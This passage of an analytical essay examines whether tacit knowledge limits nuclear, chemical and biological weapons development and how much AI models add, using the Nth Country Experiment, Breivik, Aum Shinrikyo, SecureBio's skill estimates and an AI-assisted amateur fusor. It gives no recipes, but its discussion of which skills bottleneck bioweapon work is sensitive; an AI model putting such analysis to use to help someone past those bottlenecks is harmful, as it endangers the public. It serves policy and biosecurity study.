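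He used a historian's methods, studying declassified photographs and documents, requesting more, and driving 1,300 miles to measure replicas in a museum. According to the Nuclear Museum, he also interviewed scientists, mechanics and engineers from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first bombs. He insists that nobody leaked anything to him, but some of what he learned must have come from people's memories of things that no document recorded.

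Historians rate his account highly. Wellerstein calls it the "gold standard," and a New Yorker profile excerpted by History News Network called it the most accurate account of how the bombs worked. MPR News asked several former weapon designers about it, but none would comment publicly. The praise therefore comes mostly from experts on history and arms control, who can judge whether his account fits the evidence. It would take a designer to tell whether anything important is missing. In 2004 he completed a full-scale replica of the Hiroshima bomb, which is now in a museum in Utah. Veterans of the unit that dropped the original have signed it.

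| | Nth Country physicists | Phillips | Coster-Mullen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior skill | New doctorates in physics, no weapons experience | Undergraduate in physics and engineering | Photographer and model maker, no degree |
| Human help | Laboratory staff ran calculations and experiments on request | Seminar teachers | Interviews with project veterans |
| Money | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
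| Time | About three person-years | A term paper | 24 years by 2017 |
| Materials | Excluded by the rules | None needed for a paper | None needed for a book |
| Result | A design that the laboratory judged a success | A paper that two experts thought plausible | A history that specialists praise |
| Main obstacle | Knowing what to ask; for a weapon, fissile material | None for the paper; for a weapon, fissile material | Time; for a weapon, fissile material |

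In every column, fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, is an obstacle that nobody had to face. Coster-Mullen himself says that making it is the hard part and takes a nation-state.

### Can a weapon be uninvented?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argued in 1995 that the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they grant that textbook physics will survive but hold that designing and building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge. If nobody made weapons for about two generations, the people who have that knowledge would die without training successors. Anyone who then wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it, and old diagrams would not be enough. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the loss of such knowledge in a broader account of how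 a country might permanently dismantle a weapons program.

They give three kinds of evidence. The first comes from wartime Los Alamos, where physicists expected the design to be easy once they had the material. The physicist Eugene Wigner even advised his colleague Edward Teller not to bother joining. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

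They also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers were emphatic that computer programs had not replaced their judgment, though most professionals would say the same about their own work.

The remaining evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American bomb. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of it in 1945, but Soviet scientists still took four years to build one, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original. Britain also took longer, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. These delays are hard to interpret because a country starting a nuclear program also has to produce fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this took a massive effort in a Soviet Union devastated by war, so we can't tell how much of the four years was due to missing know-how.

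Livermore's early history avoids this problem. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis recalls that the United States founded the laboratory in 1952 and gave it all the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Its designers were well-trained professionals, and they had the material. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock down the tower holding the device. Dennis says the new laboratory was trying unfamiliar designs, so a faithful copy of a proven design might have done better. Still, competent people had presumably approved both designs before the tests.

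Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge makes a program slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but seldom stops it. If news reports are right, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough fissile material for two weapons in 1982, but the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's own program. Dennis also points out that tacit knowledge can become less important over time. A standard technique for copying DNA once needed a technician with "golden hands," but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

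### What the experiment does to the argument

The Nth Country Experiment seems at first to refute MacKenzie and Spinardi. Three people who had never worked on weapons produced a credible design, mostly by reading, while the laboratory took care to keep its designers' unwritten knowledge from them. They should have failed if weapon design could only be learned by working with experienced designers.

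The experiment refutes that strong claim, but MacKenzie and Spinardi did not quite make it. In the longer version of their argument, a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they concede that earlier programs show newcomers how hard the task is, that useful tacit knowledge can come from neighboring fields, and that there may be simpler routes to a crude weapon. The first two concessions fit the Livermore physicists fairly well. They knew that a bomb was possible, which General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had called "the big secret." They had also learned to do physics research through years of supervised practice. When they needed an experiment, Livermore's experienced staff carried it out. The rules kept the staff from volunteering advice, but the physicists still benefited from their skill.

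The experiment cannot test the rest of the argument, because it left out the work in which MacKenzie and Spinardi found much of the tacit knowledge. Los Alamos needed most of its thousands of staff for work other than coming up with the basic idea. The physicists' report was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, but no machine shop ever tried. The physicists also did not know whether their design would work until people with access to secret programs and real test results told them. A real Nth country would have had no such examiners, so it would have had to test a weapon or trust its own judgment.

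The credible design shows that physicists of this quality could get through the design stage without tacit knowledge of weapons. Whether lacking it would have held them up later is an open question. Frank thought that understanding was much harder to transfer than blueprints, and at least as important to a program's success.

### Approving a plan

When an expert approves a weapon design, they are saying that it would probably work if competent people built it from the right materials. Their approval doesn't show whether the designer could build it. Dyson gave Phillips an A for a term paper in a course on arms control. The grade was good evidence that a student could find a lot of supposedly secret information in libraries, but almost no evidence that Phillips could have made a bomb.

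A good plan is some evidence of its author's ability when writing it takes the same skills as carrying it out. The Livermore design took three trained physicists well over a year, so they must have understood it. A plan is weaker evidence when its author assembled it from other people's work, and weaker still when an AI model wrote most of it. The last case is a problem for modern trials that grade written plans.

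An appendix in the Livermore reports estimates the cost of a program able to produce five to ten weapons a year. The major expense is producing fissile material, in a plant that would cost about $60 million in 1960s money to build and another $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. In one year, the plant's staff would do on the order of a hundred times as much work as the physicists did designing a weapon over the whole experiment.

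This explains how Wellerstein can doubt that the Nth Country Experiment proves much and still warn, in the MPR News article, against relying on ignorance to stop a small nation from getting the bomb. A state with enough money to build the plant can also hire physicists. The 2025 Archive account likewise calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. OpenAI counts the secrecy of nuclear information as a barrier alongside the materials, but this evidence suggests that secrecy is much weaker.

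The order could change if someone stole or bought the material. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this possibility in the 1990s, amid alarming reports of lax security in the former Soviet Union, and wrote that much would then depend on what the new owners knew. Selden, later chief scientist of the US Air Force, thought that terrorists could make a nuclear weapon if they were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Help with the design might matter a good deal to a group like that. If an AI model did all the physicists' work for a country that has to make its own material, it would save three person-years in a program that needs hundreds every year.

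## Attackers, failed attackers and the dispute over tacit knowledge

Unlike David Hahn, Sam Zeloof and the Livermore physicists, Anders Behring Breivik set out to hurt people. On July 22, 2011, he set off a car bomb outside government offices in Oslo and then attacked a youth camp on the island of Utøya. He killed 77 people, most of them with guns. He had made the bomb's explosive himself, with no scientific training. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use his case to argue that people who assess AI models are too relaxed about biological weapons.

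People who doubt this tend to cite organizations instead of individuals. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had thousands of members and millions of dollars, tried repeatedly to make biological weapons but apparently never made anyone ill with them.

### The argument from Norway

Brent and McKelvey's argument, which they wrote for RAND, runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety assessments of AI models assume that developing a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge.
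2. Breivik had no training, but he completed long and difficult chemical work with information he found online.
3. So written knowledge and persistence can be enough for a demanding technical project.
4. Producing a virus is no more complex than what Breivik did, and scientists have written down much of how to do it.
5. AI models can supply the written knowledge.
6. So the assessments understate the risk from AI.

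To support step 5, they questioned three 2024 models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that all three could accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. Like Freeman Dyson's grade for John Phillips's bomb paper, this is better evidence about the text than about what a novice could do with it. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* came out in its final version on December 31, 2025, and in its summary of the paper, RAND warns that flawed assessments may create "a false sense of security."

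Step 1 accurately describes at least some assessments. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, describes a multiple-choice test on areas where "tacit knowledge would be a bottleneck." Some of its questions have answers that only people who have tried the procedure would know. Every model scored above 63 percent, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. OpenAI therefore treated tacit knowledge as a barrier, but it also tested whether its models could overcome it.

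Someone has already put the answers to a multiple-choice test into words, so the knowledge it tests is tacit only in the weak sense. This gives Brent and McKelvey some support, because it suggests that models can provide much of what assessors call tacit knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise accepts that AI can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. It cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting written virology laboratory procedures.

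Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report scores from a test of this kind, the Virology Capabilities Test. The leading model scored 43.8 percent, and virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored 22.1 percent. These virologists presumably do virology for a living despite their low scores, so what the test measures can't be the main thing that lets someone do the work.

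### Breivik's preparations

The 22 July Commission (2012), which investigated the attacks for the Norwegian government, traced his preparations back to a company he founded in 2009. He began buying on a large scale in the autumn of 2010. On May 4, 2011, eleven weeks before the attacks, he moved from his mother's home to a farm he rented for 10,000 kroner a month. He kept his concrete plans to himself. The commission found that Norway had underestimated how much destruction one person acting alone could cause.

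He also spent a lot for an amateur. *Anders Behring Breivik*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, puts the cost of the attacks at €130,000, which he raised with nine credit cards. The article is a copy of a Wikipedia page, so it is not the best source. Even if only part of the money went to the chemical work, few hobbyists could match his budget.

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* summarizes Brent and McKelvey's account of the work, in which he had to deal with practical constraints, choose between alternatives as circumstances changed, and repeatedly find out why something had gone wrong. According to *Terrorist Target Selection*, he had more than 65 possible targets in mind, made concrete plans for about a third of them and attacked two. *The dynamics of a target selection process* attributes his choices to ideological, strategic and operational constraints, so technical trouble was at most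 one of several reasons his plans shrank.

Much of what we know about his chemistry comes from his own manifesto, which was partly a laboratory notebook and partly a manual for followers, so he had reasons to exaggerate both the difficulty of the work and his own skill. But the bomb exploded, and nobody seems to have taught him to make it, which is enough to refute the claim that such work always requires a teacher.

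It is not enough for step 3. Breivik's notes describe a man who needed more than written instructions and learned the rest by practicing. By most definitions, some of what he learned was tacit knowledge. His case therefore suggests that a determined person can acquire the necessary tacit knowledge alone, within months, not that none was necessary. This matters for AI because a better source of text would remove the obstacle if text were sufficient, but would at most shorten the work if the person also has to practice.

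Brent and McKelvey would probably reply that "tacit knowledge" is too vague a term to count as a barrier. They propose breaking it into separate capabilities and asking whether a model could give useful guidance on each. This is a sensible way to design a test, but it tends to eliminate tacit knowledge by definition, because on their account anything that someone puts into words was never tacit, or no longer is.

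### Aum Shinrikyo

Most of the reliable information about Aum's weapons comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, summarizes the findings. (He had worked on the early stages of the project.)

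By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, around two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological program, had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had pursued doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

The program began in 1990, after the cult spent heavily on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. Over the next few years, members worked on two biological agents and released the resulting products in and around Tokyo. They tested one product on mice, which showed no ill effects, and released it anyway. A member who fell into a vat of it nearly drowned but did not get sick. Some birds and pets may have died after a later release, but Bleek finds no sign that the biological program harmed any human being.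 Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

The chemical program did better, but its success was limited. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report posted by the study's publisher, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that the cult's nerve agent attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. The cult also tried to assassinate individuals with other chemical agents, but according to Bleek it failed every time.

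Danzig explained the contrast between the two programs by the kind of knowledge each required. For biology, he said, "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can follow the recipe. Endo had studied viruses, but the cult was working with bacteria, so he was close to a novice at this work despite his scientific training.

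Bleek thinks Aum most likely failed because it never obtained a harmful strain of either organism. The cult had avoided legitimate collections, apparently for fear that someone would trace the order. If he is right, the cult lacked the material it needed before its laboratory skills could be properly tested. People often cite Aum as a clear case of failure through lack of tacit knowledge, and the account above makes it look like one. Bleek adds that even with harmful strains, the cult would probably have struggled to grow the organisms and then to spread them, and its members would almost certainly have infected or poisoned themselves along the way.

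### Teams, secrecy and the stages after the laboratory

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, argues that the main obstacles have been in getting different kinds of expertise to work together over several years and stages of development. She would not attribute failures like Aum's to any single missing skill.

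Her best evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where one institute designed a biological weapon and a facility at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was supposed to produce it. Although Stepnogorsk had samples and extensive written instructions, it took five years to produce the weapon. The staff filled some of the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the site's equipment, people and conditions took three additional years of experiments. The final weapon differed slightly from the institute's design.

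Stepnogorsk is a much better test of tacit knowledge than Aum, because the staff had the material, the documents, professional training and the support of a superpower. But they lacked the designers' experience and a process that suited their own plant. Their case closely resembles that of the Glasgow physicists working with sapphire crystals, who also had to wait for a visitor from Moscow.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks secrecy makes all of this harder. Covert programs usually start with little relevant expertise, and the way they organize to avoid detection keeps people from learning from one another. The programs also have to buy equipment from whoever will sell it, and the pieces may not fit together. Even the threat of an inspection can make a program stop work, move its equipment and destroy its records.

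Aum fits this description well. Danzig's team called the Japanese police "remarkably lax," yet occasional police action led the cult to shelve its programs several times. In the fall of 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult concluded that a raid was coming and dismantled its biological and chemical facilities. The leaders also exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara. The cult had evidence from mice that its product did not work, and no AI model could have given it better information, but nobody acted on that evidence.

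Breivik planned his attack, obtained the materials, made the explosive, built the bomb and delivered it, all by himself. His case is awkward for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that no individual can have all the kinds of tacit knowledge a biological weapon requires. Working alone removes the problems of teamwork as well as the benefits, and Breivik had nobody to coordinate with, no leader to impress and no informer to worry about.

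How much this supports Brent and McKelvey depends on how many different skills the project needs. One person learned enough for a bomb. A biological weapon on the Soviet model requires selecting an agent, then production, stabilization, testing and dissemination, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says each stage needs its own expertise and can ruin the work of the one before. She points out that both the American and the Soviet programs sometimes had contamination they could not overcome. But a lone attacker doesn't need a weapon that meets military standards. Nearly all the skeptics' historical cases are programs that aimed at large-scale production, so they may overstate what a smaller, cruder attack would take.

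| | Breivik's bomb | Aum's biological program |
|---|---|---|
| Prior skill | No scientific training | A virologist and a medical doctor, no specialist in bacteria |
| Human help | None known | A large organization |
| Money | Reportedly €130,000 for the attacks as a whole | Part of a weapons budget of millions of dollars |
| Time | Under a year from the start of large-scale buying | On and off for several years from 1990 |
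| Materials | Obtained | Probably never obtained a harmful strain |
| Result | A working bomb | No known human casualties |
| Main obstacle | Repeated practical problems, solved by trial and error | Probably materials, with skill and organization close behind |

### From chemistry to biology

The case for AI risk depends on Breivik's success carrying over from chemistry to biology. Brent and McKelvey connect the two by judging that the operations Breivik described were easily more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses.

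They may be right about that, but complexity is not the same as dependence on tacit knowledge. A procedure with many steps can be easy to learn from a text if each step has a visible result, and a short one can be very hard if nobody can see whether it is working. Zeloof's chipmaking had many steps, but he could quickly test the result. It is much harder to tell whether a flask of cells is growing properly, because other organisms can get in and take over, and the contents may look much the same to an untrained eye. Danzig made a similar point when he spoke of a feel for growing bacteria.

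Aum pursued chemical and biological weapons at about the same time, with the same leader and the same money. Its chemical weapons killed people, but its biological program failed. This is better evidence than a comparison of Breivik with Aum, which differ in almost everything, but it still comes from only one organization. Endo's background did not suit his task, whereas the chemical program could buy what it needed on the open market. A cult with a bacteriologist and a harmful strain might have had the opposite results.

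Danzig's contrast does not quite fit Breivik either. Danzig said that chemistry is a matter of following the recipe for someone who is "appropriately trained." Breivik had no training, so he did better than this view would predict. That counts in Brent and McKelvey's favor, because if experts overestimated the training needed for the chemistry, they may be overestimating it for the biology too.

Breivik's choice of weapons, however, counts against the argument that his chemistry shows biological weapons are within an amateur's reach. Passages in his manifesto recommended biological weapons, but he attacked with a bomb and guns, and Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he had the means to make or spread a biological weapon. His choice doesn't show whether he judged biology too difficult or never seriously considered it.

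One success supports only a modest general claim. Breivik's case shows that formal training is not strictly necessary for one kind of difficult chemical work, but not how many people with his motives and budget would have managed it. Bleek urges the same caution about Aum, adding that few cases could be more idiosyncratic. The cult's experience shows that money, scientists and years of effort are not sufficient. Both findings are consistent with almost any estimate of the next person's chances.

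### How quickly people learn laboratory skills

The biosecurity organization SecureBio has tried to make the argument less dependent on famous cases. In October 2026 its scientists, who say they have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), a post on what beginners find hard. They argue that using “tacit knowledge” for everything from handling a pipette to the tricks of an obscure experiment makes the barrier look higher than it is, so they rank the skills by how long each takes to learn.

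| Skill | SecureBio's estimate of the time to learn it |
|---|---|
| Basic handling | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

The ranking doesn't follow the usual division of tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal kinds. Basic handling comes first in the table, even though manual skill might seem the hardest kind to acquire because nobody can learn it from a book. Expert judgment, which people could at least partly put into words, comes last. Jia and colleagues accept that such judgment is a real barrier for novices but argue that the simplest route to misuse doesn't require it. If basic skills are enough, a security policy that relies on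 people's inexperience depends on something a determined person could overcome in a few months.

As evidence, they cite the estimated 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the roughly 7,500 students who enter the iGEM competition each year. Some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

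These figures show that laboratory skills are common, which matters because it means many people are not novices. They are weaker evidence that someone working alone could learn the skills quickly. Most of those graduates learned in teaching laboratories, where an instructor could see their mistakes. Even the iGEM student who gave up laboratory work had a team to learn from. The estimates in the table are the judgments of experienced scientists, and experienced people often misremember how long it took them to become competent.

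Learning a skill is also different from being reliable at it. Suppose that a procedure has ten steps and that a beginner gets each of them right 70 percent of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 3 percent, so the beginner would need around 35 attempts on average. If practice raises the figure for each step to 90 percent, the chance of a complete success rises to about 35 percent, and three attempts are enough on average. This supports SecureBio up to a point, since fairly ordinary improvement makes a huge difference and a persistent person can keep trying. But the calculation assumes that the beginner can tell when an attempt has worked. Without that, 35 attempts produce 35 flasks of uncertain contents. (It also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. A beginner who has misunderstood something will repeat the same mistake.)

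### The skeptics' answer

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article predates SecureBio's post but contains an answer to it. Written instructions describe what worked in one place, and anyone who uses them elsewhere has to adapt them to different water, equipment and supplies. Adaptation is the fourth skill in SecureBio's table, and SecureBio estimates that it takes months to years. If every new laboratory produces some failures that the instructions don't mention, the beginner will need the fifth skill as well. SecureBio can reply that some procedures work in an ordinary laboratory without much adjustment. This is a factual question, and the answer probably varies by procedure.

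Her doubt that novices can judge a model's advice has since gained some support. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models in one 2025 trial often gave incorrect advice. But this also means that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the novices back, and developers can correct the models' errors.

Other skeptics, such as Olvera in *Tacit Knowledge*, argue that people learn delicate laboratory work from mentors, building muscle memory and a sense of how things should look and feel, and that reading the entire internet is no substitute. Participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) apparently felt something similar, since they rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This only partly supports the skeptics, because video seems to convey some of what text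 cannot, yet it is free and needs no mentor.

Studies of what AI can do on a screen do not settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues suggest, citing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's earlier work among others, that AI models may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge. Their own study covered only digital tasks, and they call its relevance to physical laboratories an open question. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI mainly gives lone actors information and help with troubleshooting, and that physical execution still limits them, while organized groups can pool their skills and make more of the same information. (They present Brent and McKelvey's paper as a response to the trial whose participants preferred YouTube, though it first appeared eight months before the results of that trial.)

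Automation might eventually make some of this dispute obsolete. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into DNA experiments. Users need less skill there than at a bench. But people built and configured the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and stepped in when equipment failed, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. The staff, rather than the user, need the tacit knowledge. This helps a law-abiding researcher almost as much as eliminating the need for that knowledge would. Someone with a criminal purpose would have to get past the staff or build a similar laboratory, and building one takes more expertise than the experiment itself.

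### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides accept that some skills take days to learn and others take years, and that a novice with instructions is not as capable as an expert. They disagree about which skills a harmful outcome requires and how fast someone can learn them alone. If the first three skills in SecureBio's table are enough, a determined novice needs months to prepare. If the novice must also diagnose undocumented failures, preparation takes years, even if the basic skills come quickly.

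The first question is harder to settle in public. A convincing demonstration that basic skills suffice for a particular weapon would amount to a guide to making it, so the people with the best evidence have good reason not to publish it. Everyone else has to rely on past weapons programs, harmless substitutes and the opinions of experts, who disagree. The speed of learning is easier to study because researchers can time beginners on safe procedures that use the same skills.

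The answers also affect how much AI could add, in a way that neither side emphasizes. If SecureBio is right that ordinary laboratory skills are enough, many people could already do harm without AI. The risk would be greater than skeptics think, but AI might account for only a small part of it. If the skeptics are right that the main obstacle is diagnosing unexpected failures, very few people can get past it now, and a model that could diagnose such failures from a novice's description would provide a lot of uplift. AI models already outperform most virologists at this on written tests. The skeptics' position therefore depends heavily on their claim that a novice in the lab could not describe the problem well enough to get the right answer, or could not carry out the fix.

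## Amateurs who built with AI help

In August 2024, Hudhayfa Nazoordeen, a 20-year-old mathematics student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, announced that he had built a fusor with Claude's help. He built it in his bedroom in a San Francisco house he was sharing with university friends for the summer. A Core Memory reporter visited him a couple of days after he posted about it, and later wrote that it seemed to be a big deal because a "total novice" had built a complex machine with AI as his major guide.

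The feat was less surprising than that description makes it sound. The machine did less than people would expect of a "fusor", Nazoordeen had more practical experience than most novices, and Claude was one of many sources of guidance.

### What the machine did

Orwig reports in *A 20 year-old built a nuclear fusion prototype in his home* that Nazoordeen spent about $2,000 and four weeks on a device roughly the size of a hand. According to TechSpot, he spent the first week working out which parts he needed and where to get them, and the second assembling the chamber and a circuit. In the third week he set everything up in his bedroom and worked on the power supply. Then he had to find and seal several tiny leaks in the vacuum system, which he called "by far the most annoying part of this project."

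The finished device produced a glowing plasma but no neutrons, so it had not achieved fusion. On fusor.net it would have belonged in the category for machines that only glow, which Richard Hull once emptied.

Nazoordeen later tried again. He had told Orwig that a device capable of fusion would probably cost him about $10,000, but Zafar reports in *Man Allegedly Achieves Nuclear Fusion At Home In $3,000 With Help From AI* that Nazoordeen and two friends built one for $3,000 in about two days. Nazoordeen had no radiation shielding, so he turned the machine on and ran to his room to hide.

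The evidence that this second machine achieved fusion is thin. Zafar's account comes from Nazoordeen's own posts and livestream. His headline includes the word "allegedly," though his first sentence states the claim as fact. Nazoordeen wrote that he aimed to detect neutrons, but Zafar gives no neutron count and names no outsider who checked one. Core Memory reports only that Nazoordeen "tried to offer up some proof" during a 36-hour livestream.

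Nazoordeen may well have succeeded, as dozens of amateurs have with similar machines. But his second result is unconfirmed without the data that Hull's forum requires or an expert's measurement like the one Carl Willis made for Aidan McMillan.

### How much of a novice he was

Nazoordeen said that he had "zero hardware experience," which is true of electronics but less true of building in general. He told Orwig that he had never worked on an electrical project, but he had built greenhouses as a teenager, some on a commercial scale according to Orwig, before he moved on to software. Earlier that summer, he had also helped Nick Foley build solar-powered houses at a month-long gathering of technology enthusiasts in northern California. He told Core Memory that this was his first real experience of sawing things, and that he had used everything he learned there on the fusor.

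Carlos Paz-Soldan, a professor of applied physics at Columbia University who had no part in the project, told Orwig that Nazoordeen was "very capable" and that the average student couldn't have done it. He was commenting on a news story and had not taught Nazoordeen, but his opinion matters because the argument from amateur projects to misuse risk depends on what average students can do with AI help. If AI helps only very capable people succeed, it adds far fewer new builders than the headlines imply.

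Nazoordeen was a novice at high voltage and vacuum work, but he was close to an expert at getting help from a model. He was an intern at Cohere, a company that makes language models, and the Core Memory reporter found his fluency with AI tools alarming to watch. Someone who only occasionally asks a chatbot questions might get much less help.

### Dividing the credit

When Nazoordeen announced the fusor, he called Claude "the secret." Orwig described a student who "wasn't afraid to ask for help," with Claude as one helper among several. Both descriptions fit the facts, because many people and tools contributed.

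| Contributor | Contribution | Bottleneck it eased |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Foley | Practice with tools | Tacit knowledge |
| Olivia Li, an engineer | Told him about the forum and got him excited | Persistence |
| fusor.net | Instructions | Explicit knowledge |
| Dozens of hobbyists | Advice and warnings | Explicit and tacit knowledge |
| Friends, roommates and other engineers | Help with the project | Tacit knowledge and time |
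| Experts he visited | Advice in person | Probably tacit knowledge |
| Claude | Finding answers in documents, troubleshooting, safety | Mostly explicit knowledge |
| Nazoordeen | Finding parts, sealing leaks, continuing after setbacks | Materials and persistence |

Claude's contribution is hard to separate from the hobbyists' because Claude was working from what they had written. Nazoordeen used Claude's Projects feature, which stores documents for the model to consult. He uploaded parts lists, diagrams, sections of books and his emails with fusor builders. A good answer from Claude might have come from its training, a manufacturer's data sheet or a hobbyist who had fixed the same fault years before.

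Claude still helped Nazoordeen use all that material. According to Core Memory, the project took shape when he began loading it into Claude, and he said that this "helped a ton." For the second machine, he credited Claude with debugging, safety advice and help in following instructions he would not otherwise have understood. He used o1 pro, an OpenAI model, for complicated wiring and assembly. Other people's emails can give a beginner a lot of explicit knowledge that he can't yet use, and a model makes it usable by connecting a particular email to a particular fault.

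Claude declined to help at first and gave detailed guidance only later, after Nazoordeen had found the forum and written to its members. A beginner who had asked only Claude would have learned little up to that point.

Other steps depended more on effort than on information a model could provide. When the several versions he ordered of one electrical part did not work, Nazoordeen phoned shop after shop in the city and then took an Uber to a supplier an hour away.

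Olivia Li's own comment is the best evidence on persistence. She had built a fusor in a New York apartment the year before, and she wrote that many people had told her they were excited about building one, but that Nazoordeen was the only one who had gone ahead and done it. These people could have found the same forum, and by the summer of 2024 they could have used the same chatbot. Access to information and AI is therefore unlikely to be what set him apart from them. (It might still be part of what kept him going, since someone who gets an answer at midnight has less reason to give up than someone who waits three days for an email.)

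### Why the shares do not add up

Even with perfect records, nobody could say what percentage of the fusor was Claude's work, because the value of each kind of help depends on what other help is available. Suppose that a student like Nazoordeen has these chances of finishing a fusor:

| Help available | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Neither the forum nor Claude | 5 percent |
| Claude only | 10 percent |
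| Forum only | 40 percent |
| Both | 60 percent |

These figures are invented to illustrate a real difficulty. Claude raises a student's chance by 5 percentage points without the forum and by 20 with it. The forum raises the chance by 35 points without Claude and by 50 with Claude. Adding the 20 points for Claude to the 50 for the forum gives 70, but the two together raise the chance by only 55.

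The Shapley value, a standard tool in game theory, is a reasonable way to divide credit for such a total. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. Here it gives Claude 12.5 points and the forum 42.5, which do add up to 55.

Uplift, unlike a Shapley share, is measured against a baseline, which here includes the forum because it is on the internet. In this example, the uplift from Claude is 20 points, well above its Shapley share.

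The 5 points that Claude adds for someone without the forum may be the most relevant figure for misuse, since a person building a weapon in secret can't ask experienced forum members for advice. If AI is most useful to people who already have good human advice, as in the table, a fusor built with both will give an exaggerated picture of how much AI would help someone working in secret.

AI could instead substitute for the forum. A student might then have a 45 percent chance with Claude alone and 50 percent with both. Claude would add 40 percentage points for a student without the forum but only 10 for a student with it, so Nazoordeen's fusor would understate the danger. He had both kinds of help from early on, so his project doesn't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

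### Builders who had no AI

Some of the people who built fusors without AI were much younger than Nazoordeen. Hackaday's *12 year old builds successful fusor at home* (2019) described Jackson Oswalt's fusor more than three years before ChatGPT's release. Robert Dwyer, who later helped verify McMillan's fusor, started his own at 15 and achieved fusion at 17, according to Gibson. All of these machines went further than Nazoordeen's first one, so a beginner clearly did not need AI to succeed.

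AI help might still have made Nazoordeen faster. His four weeks can't be compared directly with Dwyer's two years or McMillan's four, because they were working toward fusion and he stopped at plasma. A fair comparison would need the time other beginners took to reach plasma, which the hobby's records seldom include. Bob Reite took less than two months to get from plasma to fusion without AI, though he had a lifetime's experience with tools. If Nazoordeen's second machine did achieve fusion, he took longer than Reite over that stage, but we don't know how much of that time he spent on the project.

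The age difference also complicates the comparison. McMillan began at eight and had school to attend, while Nazoordeen was a university student with a free summer. Even without Claude, a 20-year-old would presumably have been quicker than an eight-year-old.

AI didn't change which parts of the work were hard. More than 20 years earlier, Hull complained that it was difficult to make the whole assembly airtight, and Nazoordeen said the vacuum was the most annoying part of his first machine and the toughest technical problem in his second. A model can suggest where a leak might be, but somebody still has to find it and seal it. TechSpot's timetable implies that Nazoordeen fixed the first machine's leaks within days, which may mean that Claude's advice was good, but may equally mean that engineers helped him or that the chamber was simple.

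The low cost of Nazoordeen's second machine is not clear evidence of AI help either. He estimated that it would have cost about $15,000 with readily available equipment, five times what he paid, and he credited publicly available guides with the saving. Steven Udotong, the New Jersey teenager with an engineer father, had spent a similar sum on a fusor that was still unfinished.

The second machine also took days instead of weeks, but Nazoordeen had already built one fusor and knew which parts had given him trouble. Practice alone can greatly reduce the time a task takes, as in Harry Collins's imaginary example of an experiment that goes much faster after the first success. The extra friends and the newer OpenAI model could each have helped too. Since Nazoordeen used AI both times, comparing the two builds can't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

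### The attempt that nobody saw

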